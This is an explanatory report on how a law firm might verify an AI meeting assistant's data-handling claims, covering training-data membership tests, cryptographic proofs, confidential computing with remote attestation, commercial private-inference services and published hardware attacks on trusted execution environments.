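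No such rates exist for commercial models, and Lau and colleagues call their results on those models exploratory. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, and gave the expected token at only about 1% of positions. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the method did not clearly separate older collections from ones published in 2026. A strong model guesses common text correctly whether or not it has memorised it, which leaves few changes to count. The method also requires the caller to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow on newer models. A negative result on a current commercial model should therefore hardly change the law firm's opinion.

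The test also has a practical problem, because the firm would have to send the company it suspects the openings of its own transcripts, with extracts from others. It could use invented meetings instead, but only if it had fed a hundred of them through the assistant before the model's training began.

A test is more likely to work on the app vendor than on the model provider. If the vendor fine-tunes a small model (trains an existing model further) on its customers' meetings, those meetings make up a large share of the new data, and the vendor may train on them several times. The model will then learn more from each meeting.

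In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which a trainer tries to hide what data a model was trained on. They fine-tuned a model on 7,000 real patient-doctor conversations from an online clinic. In their scenario, the trainer claims to have used only synthetic conversations written by ChatGPT, and may have paraphrased the clinic's data first or passed its content on through a second model.

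A standard membership test failed to detect training on a clinic's conversations after the trainer had paraphrased them. In this test, a lower score suggests that a text was in the training data, but the real conversations scored 0.411 and the synthetic ones 0.115. Huang and colleagues explain that ChatGPT's prose is simpler and more predictable, so it gets a lower score from any model. A law firm could wrongly conclude that its provider had not trained on its data if it compared its lawyers' rambling conversations with tidy invented text.

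Huang and colleagues' method has the model generate many text samples and compares their meaning and word choice with the owner's collection. A trainer can disguise individual sentences, but the model has to keep the substance and vocabulary of the data to be useful. Words typical of the clinic's conversations, such as "query" and "consult", remained after every attempt at disguise. The researchers report that their method consistently beat existing ones on medical and legal data.

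The test checks whether a model's output resembles one owner's text more than text from an independent collection. That would be hard to establish for the law firm, because its meetings would be mixed with those of dozens of other firms that use the same legal vocabulary. A match might show that the vendor had trained on law firms' meetings, but not that it had used this firm's. Even so, a vendor that had promised every customer not to train on their data would need to explain the match. Huang and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same technique to extract private information from a model, so publishing a successful audit might show others where to look.

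### Why none of these tests can confirm deletion

After the Grok Build findings, Elon Musk promised that xAI would delete everything users had uploaded. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that it was unclear how customers could independently verify this. The researcher who had recorded the uploads, cereblab, could see that new uploads had stopped but could not confirm the deletion, because it happens on xAI's storage and does not change the traffic from a user's computer.

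The law firm would have the same trouble after deleting a meeting. Each copy that might remain has at most one test that could reveal it:

| Copy that might remain | Test that could reveal it | Why the test might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript in the app vendor's database | Access request | The vendor searches only the live product and overlooks a test environment |
| Abuse-monitoring log at the model provider | Access request | The log is filed under the vendor's account, not a person's name |
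| Prompt cache | Timing | The provider's response times hide the speed-up, as DeepSeek's did |
| Backup at the cloud host | Usually none | Nobody searches backups to answer a request |
| Training set | Canary | The company has not yet trained or released a model on it, or the model retained too little |

Traffic recording isn't in the table because it shows data leaving the laptop, which happened before the deletion. Developers who had used Grok Build could still use cereblab's recordings to work out which passwords and keys xAI might hold, and replace them without waiting for proof that the copies were gone. The law firm cannot replace a client's settlement position, so it would be safer not to send recordings of its most sensitive meetings.

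### Proofs that a provider ran or scored the right model

Cryptographers have developed ways for a provider to prove facts about its model without revealing the model. Vendors may offer these proofs as evidence of trustworthiness. They can be strong evidence of those facts, but not of how the provider handles customer data.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for catching providers that charge for a strong model but quietly run a cheaper one, reduce the precision of the model's arithmetic, or bill for more tokens than they used. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. Once the replies arrive, the provider has to prove that each came from the model it advertised, to within normal rounding errors. The provider doesn't know in advance which requests it will have to prove, so cheating on many of them is risky. If it cheats on 10% of requests and each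 proof has only a 1% chance of exposing a cheat, about 3,000 audited requests are enough to catch it 95% of the time. The checks reduce the provider's capacity by about 1%.

A provider that ran the advertised model on the partner's transcript, billed correctly and then copied the transcript to a training set would pass all of these checks. The system was designed for providers that cheat to save money on computing, and storing text costs very little.

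*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a provider proves how well its model predicts text that an auditor picks. The provider first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Because the provider commits before it sees the text, it cannot adjust the model to suit. The proof doesn't cover the training process or the training data, so it is less relevant here than the paper's term for it, "proof of training", suggests. Earlier systems did try to prove each step of training, but one needed about 15 minutes per step even for a modest image-recognition network. zkLLMPoT took 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main operations of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion.

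The proof could still improve the canary test. An auditor could submit the planted string and the 999 unsent ones and receive a proven score for each, which most commercial APIs do not provide. The provider would have to cooperate, and if it had trained a separate model on customers' transcripts, it could commit to the model that was not trained on them.

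## Confidential computing and remote attestation

Traffic recordings and canaries give the law firm evidence of what a provider has already done with the firm's text, while confidential computing limits what the provider's machines can do with it. The provider decrypts each prompt only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Before sending anything, the customer can use remote attestation to check which code the TEE has loaded.

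### What the hardware isolates

A cloud host divides each physical server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A control program called the hypervisor manages them and, on an ordinary server, can read everything in their memory. So can any employee or intruder who controls the hypervisor.

Recent server processors from AMD and Intel can run confidential virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version. A small security processor on the chip creates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's data before writing it to the server's memory. The hypervisor can still pause the virtual machine or switch it off, but it can read only encrypted data, and the hardware detects attempts to alter that data.

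Customers still have to trust AMD's design, firmware and keys, and they have to trust whoever houses the server not to tamper with it physically. (Researchers have defeated TEEs both through firmware flaws and by tampering with the memory hardware.)

Confidential computing keeps the cloud host out of the model provider's virtual machine, but not the provider itself, which chose the software inside. If that software copies every transcript to a training set, the hardware will still run it. The customer therefore needs to know exactly which software is running.

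### One prompt, step by step

Suppose the model provider runs its summarising model in a confidential virtual machine, and the app vendor's software checks that machine before sending it the partner's transcript.

The check depends on something that happens when the machine starts. The security processor loads the starting software into encrypted memory one page (a small block) at a time and keeps a running hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the input changes. With each page it calculates

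*H*new = SHA-384(*H*old, hash of the page, its address, type and permissions),

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. The final value is the measurement, which identifies the exact code and settings loaded. Since every step includes the previous hash, a single changed byte or a different loading order produces a different measurement.

The virtual machine then generates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the machine's encrypted memory, can decrypt it.

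Now the vendor's software sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The virtual machine combines the challenge with its public key,

*R* = SHA-512(challenge, public key),

and asks the security processor for an attestation report containing *R*. A SHA-512 hash is 64 bytes long, which exactly fills the space that AMD reserves for the machine's own data. The security processor adds the measurement, the firmware version and the machine's settings. It signs the result with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into that particular chip.

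The vendor's software checks the signature against a chain of certificates that ends in AMD's root key. It should carry its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a fake one. It also checks that AMD hasn't revoked the chip's certificate, that the firmware is recent enough, and that debug mode is off, since debug mode would expose the machine's memory. It then checks that the measurement is on a list of approved versions and recalculates *R* from its own challenge and the public key it received.

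If any check fails, the software sends nothing. If they all pass, it encrypts the transcript with the public key, so only the machine with the matching private key can read it. The machine encrypts the summary in the same way before returning it.

The challenge stops the provider from replaying an old report from a machine it has since altered. Including the public key in the report stops an intermediary from forwarding a genuine report with their own key and then reading the transcript.

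A TEE can keep customer data confidential only if the data stays encrypted until it reaches the TEE. Many online services decrypt traffic at the edge of their network and pass it on internally. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model provider Anthropic, explains that such a service does not keep customer data confidential from the company that decrypts it, even if the model runs in a TEE.

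In the law firm's case, the app vendor's server has the same effect because it holds the readable transcript before contacting the model provider. A TEE at the provider therefore protects the transcript from the provider but not from the vendor. To protect the text from the partner's laptop onward, the vendor would have to run its own servers in TEEs too, and the laptop app would have to verify the attestation. The vendor also wrote that app, so someone independent should examine it.

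### Joining the GPU to the processor

Most of a model's computation runs on GPUs, separate chips with their own memory. If a confidential virtual machine sent transcripts to an ordinary GPU, they would be readable there. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip starts only with verified firmware and can prove its state to an outside system. In confidential mode, it blocks outside access to its memory and encrypts everything that passes between it and the virtual machine.

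The GPU and the processor sign separate attestation reports. The customer needs to know that the reports belong together, because a provider could otherwise pair a genuine processor report with one from a GPU in another building. In *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), the virtual machine collects the GPU's signed token and includes it in the data that the processor signs. *OpenPcc* (2026) instead sends both sets of evidence to a checking service run by Intel, which returns one signed token covering the processor and the GPU. This is simpler for the customer's software, but it relies on Intel's service as well as Intel's chips.

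Some AI chips have no confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe ways to attach such a chip to a protected virtual machine, but they warn that this does not fully protect the data, which travels unencrypted between the chip and the virtual machine.

The strongest models create a further difficulty because they are too large for one GPU. OpenPcc ties one processor to one GPU and leaves larger systems to future work. Nvidia's method can check several GPUs and the switches that connect them, but only if every chip comes from Nvidia. A customer of a large model would need assurance about every chip that handles the transcript and every link between those chips.

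### Why a measurement says nothing about behaviour

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does, a distinction Asad and colleagues describe as "identity, not behavior". Software that saves every prompt can still have a valid measurement. If the provider alone supplies the list of approved measurements, the customer learns only that the provider is running the software it meant to run.

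The measurement also covers only what the machine loaded at the start, typically its firmware, the core of its operating system and some settings, and not programs downloaded later. Careful designers have the measured software check everything that loads afterwards, for example by comparing each block of the disk with a hash included in the measurement. Even then, an attacker who exploits a bug in the running software does not change the measurement.

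To show what the hashed program does, the provider can publish its source code, the human-readable text of the program. A reviewer could read it and find any line that writes prompts to a log. But the machine runs a built version, and the reviewer has to know that the provider built it from the published source.

A reproducible build lets outsiders check that a measurement corresponds to the published source code, because anyone who follows the build instructions gets exactly the same file and therefore the same measurement. This is difficult to achieve, since a date embedded in a file or an unspecified library version is enough to change the hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. Where that isn't possible, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the built file with the source, or using a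 build that an independent third party has checked.

A provider could still show reviewers one version of its software and run another for a particular customer. A transparency log, a public list of software versions that its operator can only add to, makes this much riskier for the provider. The customer's software refuses to connect to any machine whose measurement is not in the log. The log's operator usually arranges the entries in a tree of hashes, which lets the software confirm that a version is listed by checking about log₂(*n*) hashes in a log of *n* entries, or 20 for a million entries. The provider could still add a bad version, but doing so would leave a permanent public record for researchers to find.

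These protections help only if someone competent reviews the code, and reviews it again after each change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect this to be a modest amount of work, because the protected software can be a general-purpose loader that works with many models and seldom needs to change. But NEAR AI, a small service already in operation, has gone through dozens of versions since July 2026.

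### Code that would support "not stored"

Suppose the law firm's adviser can read the source code and confirm that it matches the running measurement. To support the claim that the model provider does not store transcripts, the code would need at least these properties:

| Property | What the adviser would look for | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No disk writes | A read-only disk, working files held only in memory, crash dumps turned off, and the prompt cache wiped after use | A forgotten debugging option that saves failed requests |
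| No outbound network | The machine answers encrypted requests and can open no other connection | Error messages or usage statistics that contain customers' text |
| No operator login | No remote shell, no administrator account, and no command that changes the running software | A bug that lets an outsider run commands |

These properties protect transcripts only in combination. A machine without a disk can still send transcripts to a logging service, and an engineer who logs in to a machine with no outgoing connections can still read them.

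A real service can't have a completely closed network, because the provider needs to count tokens for billing and to notice when a machine fails. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, described below, leaves out general-purpose logging and lets only pre-specified kinds of log entry leave the machine. A reviewer can then check a short list of fields instead of every line of code that might print something. Apple's machines do have disks, but they discard the disk encryption keys at every restart, so data stored before a restart can't be read afterwards.

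Misuse monitoring that stores selected exchanges, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does, also needs a way to send those exchanges out. If a provider combined such a system with a TEE, it would have to change its claim from "not stored" to "not stored except under these rules", and the adviser would need to read the code that decides which exchanges leave the TEE.

The vendor's own training is a separate problem because it happens on other machines at another time. Chantasantitam and colleagues extend attestation to training. Their system runs a training job inside a confidential virtual machine and signs fingerprints of the input dataset and the resulting model. Training programs read records in random order, so the system uses a hash that gives the same result in any order. They report that the system adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations. The app vendor could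 use it to prove that its summarising model came from a particular dataset. Someone would still have to check that dataset for the firm's transcripts, and the proof would not rule out a second model trained elsewhere.

### What outsiders can inspect in Apple's, Google's and Meta's services

Three large companies already process some consumer requests this way. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI tasks too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple logs the software images that its servers run, and customers' devices send data only to servers whose software is in the log. Researchers can run the images on their own Macs, and Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

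OpenPcc's developers identify two weaknesses in Apple's design. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so an outsider can inspect the running software but not rebuild it. Apple also makes the chips that attest to the software, so a customer who distrusts Apple as an operator still has to trust its chips. Apple tries to reduce this risk by X-raying the circuit boards during manufacturing and comparing them with reference images, while an outside observer monitors the process. It also sends requests through relays run by other companies, which makes it difficult to steer a particular person's request to a compromised machine.

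Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for features on its own devices. OpenPcc's developers found that Google had published neither the source code nor the built software, so outsiders depend on Google's technical description and a review by NCC Group, a British security consultancy. NCC Group found that, in some conditions, someone could use timing to identify users despite the relay that hides their internet addresses. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal. The reviewers also found three flaws in the attestation system. They concluded overall that Google had done a good deal to prevent exposure of users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it.

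Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages, uses processors from AMD and GPUs from Nvidia, so companies other than Meta vouch for the hardware. Meta had the US security firm Trail of Bits review the service and published the results. The reviewers found that Meta's attestation reports included no fresh challenge, so an attacker who had physically extracted a machine's key could have kept presenting the same old report. Meta fixed this. The reviewers also found that a malicious server could give one user a distinctive relay key and use it to recognise that user's requests.

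Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem because changing a single instruction in one program could create a backdoor. By late 2025 Meta had made some progress, but outsiders still couldn't fully rebuild the software. The review is good evidence that outside experts can find serious errors in the code they are given, but without reproducible builds, nobody else could confirm that the same code was running.

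### Smaller services and their volunteer reviewers

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice are much smaller companies that sell private access to AI models. Phala and NEAR AI publish far more of their code than Google does, and anyone can inspect their hardware evidence. An outsider can compare the software that ran on a given day with the published source, using certificates kept in public logs.

This software is open to inspection, but few professionals have reviewed it so far, and volunteers do most of the reviewing. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, found only one professional audit, a 2025 review by the firm zkSecurity of a component that all three services rely on. Miller knew of no private AI service that pays people for reporting flaws.

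teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. In August it noticed that some administrative controls had no password. In September it noticed that only one piece of NEAR AI's own software stood between those controls and the internet. It missed two further flaws that an attacker used in November. Phala also had a break-in that month, on a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protections of the trusted execution environment.

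A researcher called KTibow found a different kind of flaw in Venice, which resells access to models at other companies. Venice encrypts the user's question to the protected machine, and the machine encrypts its answer to a key that the user supplies. But that key was in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrote every time, so an insider could have substituted another key and read the answers.

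Four earlier volunteer reviews of the same code, including one by Miller, had missed this flaw. If each review had an independent 50% chance of finding it, the chance that all four would miss it was 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Either the flaw was much harder to find than that, or the reviewers tended to miss the same things. Either way, a buyer should not treat four clean reviews as four separate pieces of evidence.

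| Service | What outsiders can examine | Who vouches for the hardware | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The software images and some source code | Apple | Researchers, with rewards for flaws |
| Google Private AI Compute | A technical description | AMD for processors, Google for its AI chips | NCC Group |
| Meta Private Processing | Published reviews, and a third party's log of approved software | AMD and Nvidia | Trail of Bits, among others |
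| Phala and NEAR AI | Source code, attestation reports and public logs | Chip makers such as Intel and Nvidia | One professional audit of a shared component, and volunteers |

Other companies are publishing code, or say they will. TikTok released its Private Verifiable Compute as open source in December 2025. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) says companies can run it on their own premises as well as in the cloud. The Canadian AI company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer separate machines. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that Cohere planned to open-source the full serving software so that independent auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or export data. Until Cohere releases the code, customers have to accept the company's account of what the software does.

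### A prototype on ordinary hardware

OpenPcc's developers wanted to show that any company could build a service like Apple's with hardware on general sale. (A start-up called Confident Security has a separate project with almost the same name.) They first drew up seven requirements:

- encryption that ends only inside the protected machine
- no data left after a request
- reproducible builds
- anonymity for users
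- remote attestation
- hardware that someone other than the operator vouches for
- no reliance on one company's private technology

They then graded six earlier designs, including those of Apple, Google and Anthropic, using only public evidence. None met all seven. Most important for buyers, nobody could rebuild the software in any of the company designs from source and confirm its measurement.

The prototype runs Llama-3 8B, a small open model, on a server with an Intel processor and one H100. A gateway passes encrypted requests to the protected machine and never holds the keys. The customer's software checks the signature on the combined attestation token, compares the token's contents with a policy, and confirms that the machine's public key belongs to that token. After each request, the machine wipes the decrypted prompt and the prompt cache.

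The prototype doesn't yet meet the developers' own standard. They give it full marks on all seven requirements in their comparison, but they say under future work that the privacy relay, the reproducible build and the transparency log don't exist yet. The gateway can therefore see users' IP addresses, and the machine starts from a standard Debian Linux image that outsiders can't match to published source code.

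Some of the checks are also lax. The customer's software accepts a processor whose firmware is out of date. The developers' list of implemented checks names only one measurement of the virtual machine, that of its firmware, which would not by itself identify the program that reads the prompt. Their comparison table gives Google full marks for having an outside party vouch for its hardware, although they criticise Google in the text for lacking one.

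The prototype is therefore better evidence that attested AI is fast enough on ordinary hardware than that customers can verify it. The developers believe nobody has yet achieved a fully reproducible image of a whole virtual machine at production scale.

### What the protection costs

Checking an attestation report takes a few seconds, which would be far too slow if the software did it for every request. In the OpenPcc prototype, collecting the evidence and getting Intel's signature on it took about 2,032 milliseconds, while the customer's own checks took 1.53. The customer can reuse the result for about five minutes. If it sends *N* requests in that time, the cost per request in milliseconds is

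2,032 / *N* + 1.53,

or about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and less than 4 for 1,000. The price of this saving is that the customer relies on a report that may be several minutes old.

The model also runs a little slower. The prototype took a median of 6.7% longer to begin its reply than the same service without protection, and it generated text about 3.8% more slowly. The worst case was a 29% delay for a single 32-token prompt. The difference almost disappeared with large batches of 1,024-token prompts, because the GPU's own work took up nearly all the time.

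Biderman and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 on an H100 with an AMD processor. A model with 3 billion parameters ran about 28.5% slower when it handled 4 to 16 requests at once, which is typical of online chat. A model with 8 billion parameters ran 4.6% slower. With 32 billion parameters, the loss in requests per second averaged 0.3%. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data passing between the processor and the GPU, and a larger model spends more of its time calculating on the GPU. Protection therefore slows the processing of long texts, such as the law firm's transcripts, the least. The slowdown grew when the server handled 32 or more requests at once, as it might for an overnight job.

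The overhead of confidential computing rises sharply when a company switches models often. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in turn on one H100, loading each as requests for it arrived. The unprotected system handled 45% to 70% more requests. It finished about 70% of them within 40 seconds, compared with 50% for the protected one, although both finished more than 90% within 80 seconds. Most of the difference came from decrypting each model as it loaded. An app vendor that rented one GPU for both transcription and summaries could face this penalty, but a large provider that keeps one model loaded all day would not.

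Cryptographic methods that need no trusted hardware are much slower. THOR, a system that computes on text without decrypting it, produces about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 500-token summary would take more than 40 minutes. The OpenPcc prototype generated about 88 tokens per second for a single user, so the same summary would take about six seconds.

### What the main APIs offer today

Judging by public announcements, no large model provider had made remote attestation generally available in its main API by early December 2026. OpenAI was the closest. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of a feature called Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, Paktechstan, 2026) reports that prompts stay encrypted while the system processes them in "attested confidential environments". OpenAI had introduced the wider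 programme at its developer conference in September. The feature is in alpha and has no published price, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026). In a conference talk earlier in 2026, OpenAI's Tetali called the field "an open area of exploration" and invited others to help set standards.

Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles and does not describe a service customers can buy. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards cover stored logs, not what happens while the model runs.

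The paper also distinguishes two uses of a TEE in "confidential inference", protecting customers' data and protecting the provider's model from theft by the cloud host. A provider can do either without the other, so one that protected only its model could truthfully advertise confidential computing and still read every prompt.

Google's Private AI Compute serves features in Google's own products. It does not give an app vendor an attestation report to check before sending a prompt to the Gemini API. In 2024, Microsoft previewed confidential processing for Whisper, a speech-transcription model. This would have covered the meeting assistant's transcription but not its summaries.

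The app vendor could instead run an open model in a confidential virtual machine, which the large cloud hosts rent out, and give the law firm the source code and the expected measurement. It would lose access to the strongest models, which their developers do not release, and would have to maintain the system itself. It would also need to choose the cloud service carefully. Biderman and colleagues built their demonstration on Microsoft's cloud, where part of the virtual machine's software was closed, and acknowledged that users therefore had to trust Microsoft.

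If the vendor says it already uses an attested service, the law firm can ask which program checks the reports, who maintains the list of approved measurements, and what happens when a check fails. The vendor's engineer can demonstrate a failed check on a video call by changing one character of the approved measurement in a test copy of the software and trying to send an invented transcript. The software should refuse to send it. If a summary comes back anyway, the software is not enforcing the check.

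## Attacks on and gaps in remote attestation

If the model provider's attestation report passes every check by the app vendor's software, the vendor has good evidence that a genuine chip loaded the expected code. Whether the partner's transcript stays private once the software sends it also depends on the chip maker, whoever holds the machine, and how well the provider wrote the code.

### What a buyer still has to trust

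According to Asad and colleagues, a customer of AMD's protected virtual machines has to assume that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, that it keeps its root keys secret, that the security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaw, and that AMD's servers hand out authentic certificates. The customer's software can't test any of these assumptions because its checks end at AMD's root key.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers the worst case, in which a chip maker and a spy agency work together. According to the survey, they could produce valid attestations for a fake TEE and add it to a service, possibly without anyone noticing. They still might not be able to decrypt what a genuine TEE was doing. Few law firms need to worry about this, though one that acts for a foreign government might.

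The customer also has to trust anyone with physical access to the machine, and trust that the measured code is correct. Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks reviewing Meta's WhatsApp service and found 28 issues, eight of them severe (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025).

Several of the severe flaws left the attestation valid. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement, so a malicious Meta employee could have used the file to make the protected machine run extra code, for instance to copy every message to another server. The measurement also left out the tables that list attached devices for the operating system, so a hostile hypervisor could have added a fake device with access to protected memory.

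Meta fixed both flaws before launch. It resolved 16 issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed, giving written reasons. The reviewers blamed the implementation rather than the idea of a TEE, and they expect other services to make the same mistakes. A small provider that has never paid for such a review has probably made some of them.

### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Two attacks from autumn 2025 exploit the same weakness in server processors. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker who can watch or redirect traffic between the processor and the memory can exploit this repetition. Both attacks require someone to install a small circuit board inside the server.

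Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a circuit board for less than 50 euros and used it in an attack called Battering RAM. The attack let them read protected memory on servers with Intel's SGX, which isolates part of a program, and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolates a whole virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affects systems with DDR4 memory, an older type that many servers still use.

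The same team demonstrated a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024 with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. AMD responded with a check that runs when the server starts, and the attestation report now records whether the check finished. The Battering RAM board evades this check by behaving normally during start-up and misdirecting the processor afterwards. KU Leuven says that the attack leaves no trace and that the makers can't easily fix the weakness because it lies in the hardware.

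*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to DDR5 memory, which the newest servers use. The researchers put the cost at under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. On an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, they extracted the key that the machine's attestation reports depend on. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's reports.

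*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack that takes about three minutes and requires control of the server's operating system. A passing technician would find it difficult to gain that control, but the company that runs the server has both the time and the control.

Neither AMD nor Intel offered a fix. AMD wrote in its security bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel took the same position in its own *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing chips with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues.

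### The root secret of AMD's Milan processors

In 2026, two researchers in Beijing broke AMD's attestation without opening the server. They attacked the mechanism AMD uses to protect customers from old, flawed firmware.

Each AMD chip contains a root secret. For firmware with version number *v*, from 0 to 255, the chip derives its signing key from

hash applied (255 − *v*) times to the root secret.

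Version 10 uses 245 rounds of hashing and version 20 uses 235. An attacker who breaks version 10 can keep hashing to get the values for older versions, but cannot reverse the hash to get the value for version 20. A customer who accepts only version 20 or later should therefore be safe from flaws in version 10, as long as nobody learns the root secret.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full administrative control of the server and the ability to install old firmware, both of which a cloud host has. With the root secret, the attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version, so requiring the newest version no longer helps.

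In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD called the first step a "legacy attack" that it had mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on modern firmware. It told Shen and Qin that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first. This answer is reassuring if the operator keeps the server's firmware up to date, but an operator who wanted the secret could install the old version, extract the secret once, and then claim to run the new one. The flawed start-up code is built permanently into the chip. AMD's answer therefore does little for the customers who need attestation most, those who don't trust the operator.

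Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. AMD certifies signing keys separately for each processor family, so the vendor's software can refuse reports from Milan chips and accept those from newer chips. Intel had a comparable failure in the ÆPIC Leak, where a flaw in the processor's internal code let attackers forge attestations using software alone.

| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker needs | What failed | Makers' reply |
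|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical access; equipment under €50 | Secrecy of protected memory | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system; equipment under $1,000 | Intel's attestation key; secrets inside AMD virtual machines | Out of scope |
| Milan key extraction (2026) | AMD Milan | Administrative control and old firmware | The root secret behind AMD's attestation keys | AMD mitigated the first step in 2021 and plans nothing further |

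### What a thief can do with a signing key

An intruder who steals a TEE's signing key can make any ordinary server pose as a TEE, and so no longer needs to break into one. This is worse than reading one prompt from a TEE's memory, which exposes only that prompt.

When the vendor's software sends its challenge, the thief's server writes a report containing that challenge, the approved measurement and the server's own public key, and signs it with the stolen key. Every check passes because the signature is genuine. The vendor's software then encrypts the transcript so that only the thief's server can read it. The fresh challenge doesn't prevent this attack because it only blocks replays of old reports, and the thief can sign new ones.

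If the law firm sends 40 transcripts a day and nobody notices the theft for 90 days, the thief can collect 3,600 transcripts, along with the text of every other customer whose requests reach the server. The thief must receive the requests to do this, which is hard for an outsider but easy for a model provider that decides where its customers' traffic goes.

The theft also undermines the link between the processor's report and the GPU's, because someone who holds the processor's key can sign any pairing of the two. Chuang and colleagues borrowed a valid Nvidia report from another computer and passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads with no protection. They did this with dstack, software from Phala that runs programs inside protected virtual machines.

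Chip makers can revoke a compromised chip's certificate, but only after someone discovers and reports that its signing key was stolen. Attestation reports forged with that key look the same as real ones.

### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD and Intel do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks like Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Asad and colleagues, who wrote their guide at the company Confidential.ai, think the new attacks confirm that this exclusion was right. In their account, the customer trusts the cloud host to guard the building but not to operate the software. This can make sense because, at a large cloud host, many engineers can reach a server remotely, while far fewer people can open one, and those who do have to get past locks and cameras.

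The exclusion also has a technical reason. Intel's older protection for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but it covered at most 512 MB of memory. Current server processors cover up to a terabyte. Even a small model with 3 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 6 GB, about 12 times the old limit.

Critics answer that a customer who distrusts the host distrusts the party that has physical control of the machine. Before either attack became public, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that an attestation report identifies the chip and the code but not who operates the server. Even a customer who trusts a particular cloud host's buildings therefore cannot tell whether the server is in one of them or in a provider's back room.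 A well-run data centre does not rule out physical attacks either, since KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware.

The two sides mostly agree about what the hardware does but disagree about whether the trust it still requires is acceptable. That depends on who has physical possession of the servers. If the model provider rents them from a large cloud host, the law firm can reasonably expect the host not to open them on the provider's behalf. If the provider owns the data centre, it could open the servers itself, and its promise is the one the firm wanted to check. Attestation would still constrain the provider's engineers, but a provider determined to read the transcripts could do so with less than $1,000 of equipment.

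### Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor

Several groups have proposed adding evidence of where a machine is and who looks after it. Without this evidence, a thief can use a key from any genuine, vulnerable chip, and can most easily steal one from a machine in their own possession. If the customer accepts only chips that a trusted organisation has vouched for, the thief has to steal a key from one of those.

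*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the TEE's report with evidence from a TPM, a separate security component that records how the server started. The cloud host certifies the TPM, and the system checks that both pieces of evidence come from the same physical machine. The customer has to trust the cloud host not to tamper with its own servers. The paper argues that a host that did so would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. The prototype runs on Intel servers at Google Cloud, and AMD's current chips lack a feature it requires. If someone breaks the extra check, the customer is left with ordinary attestation.

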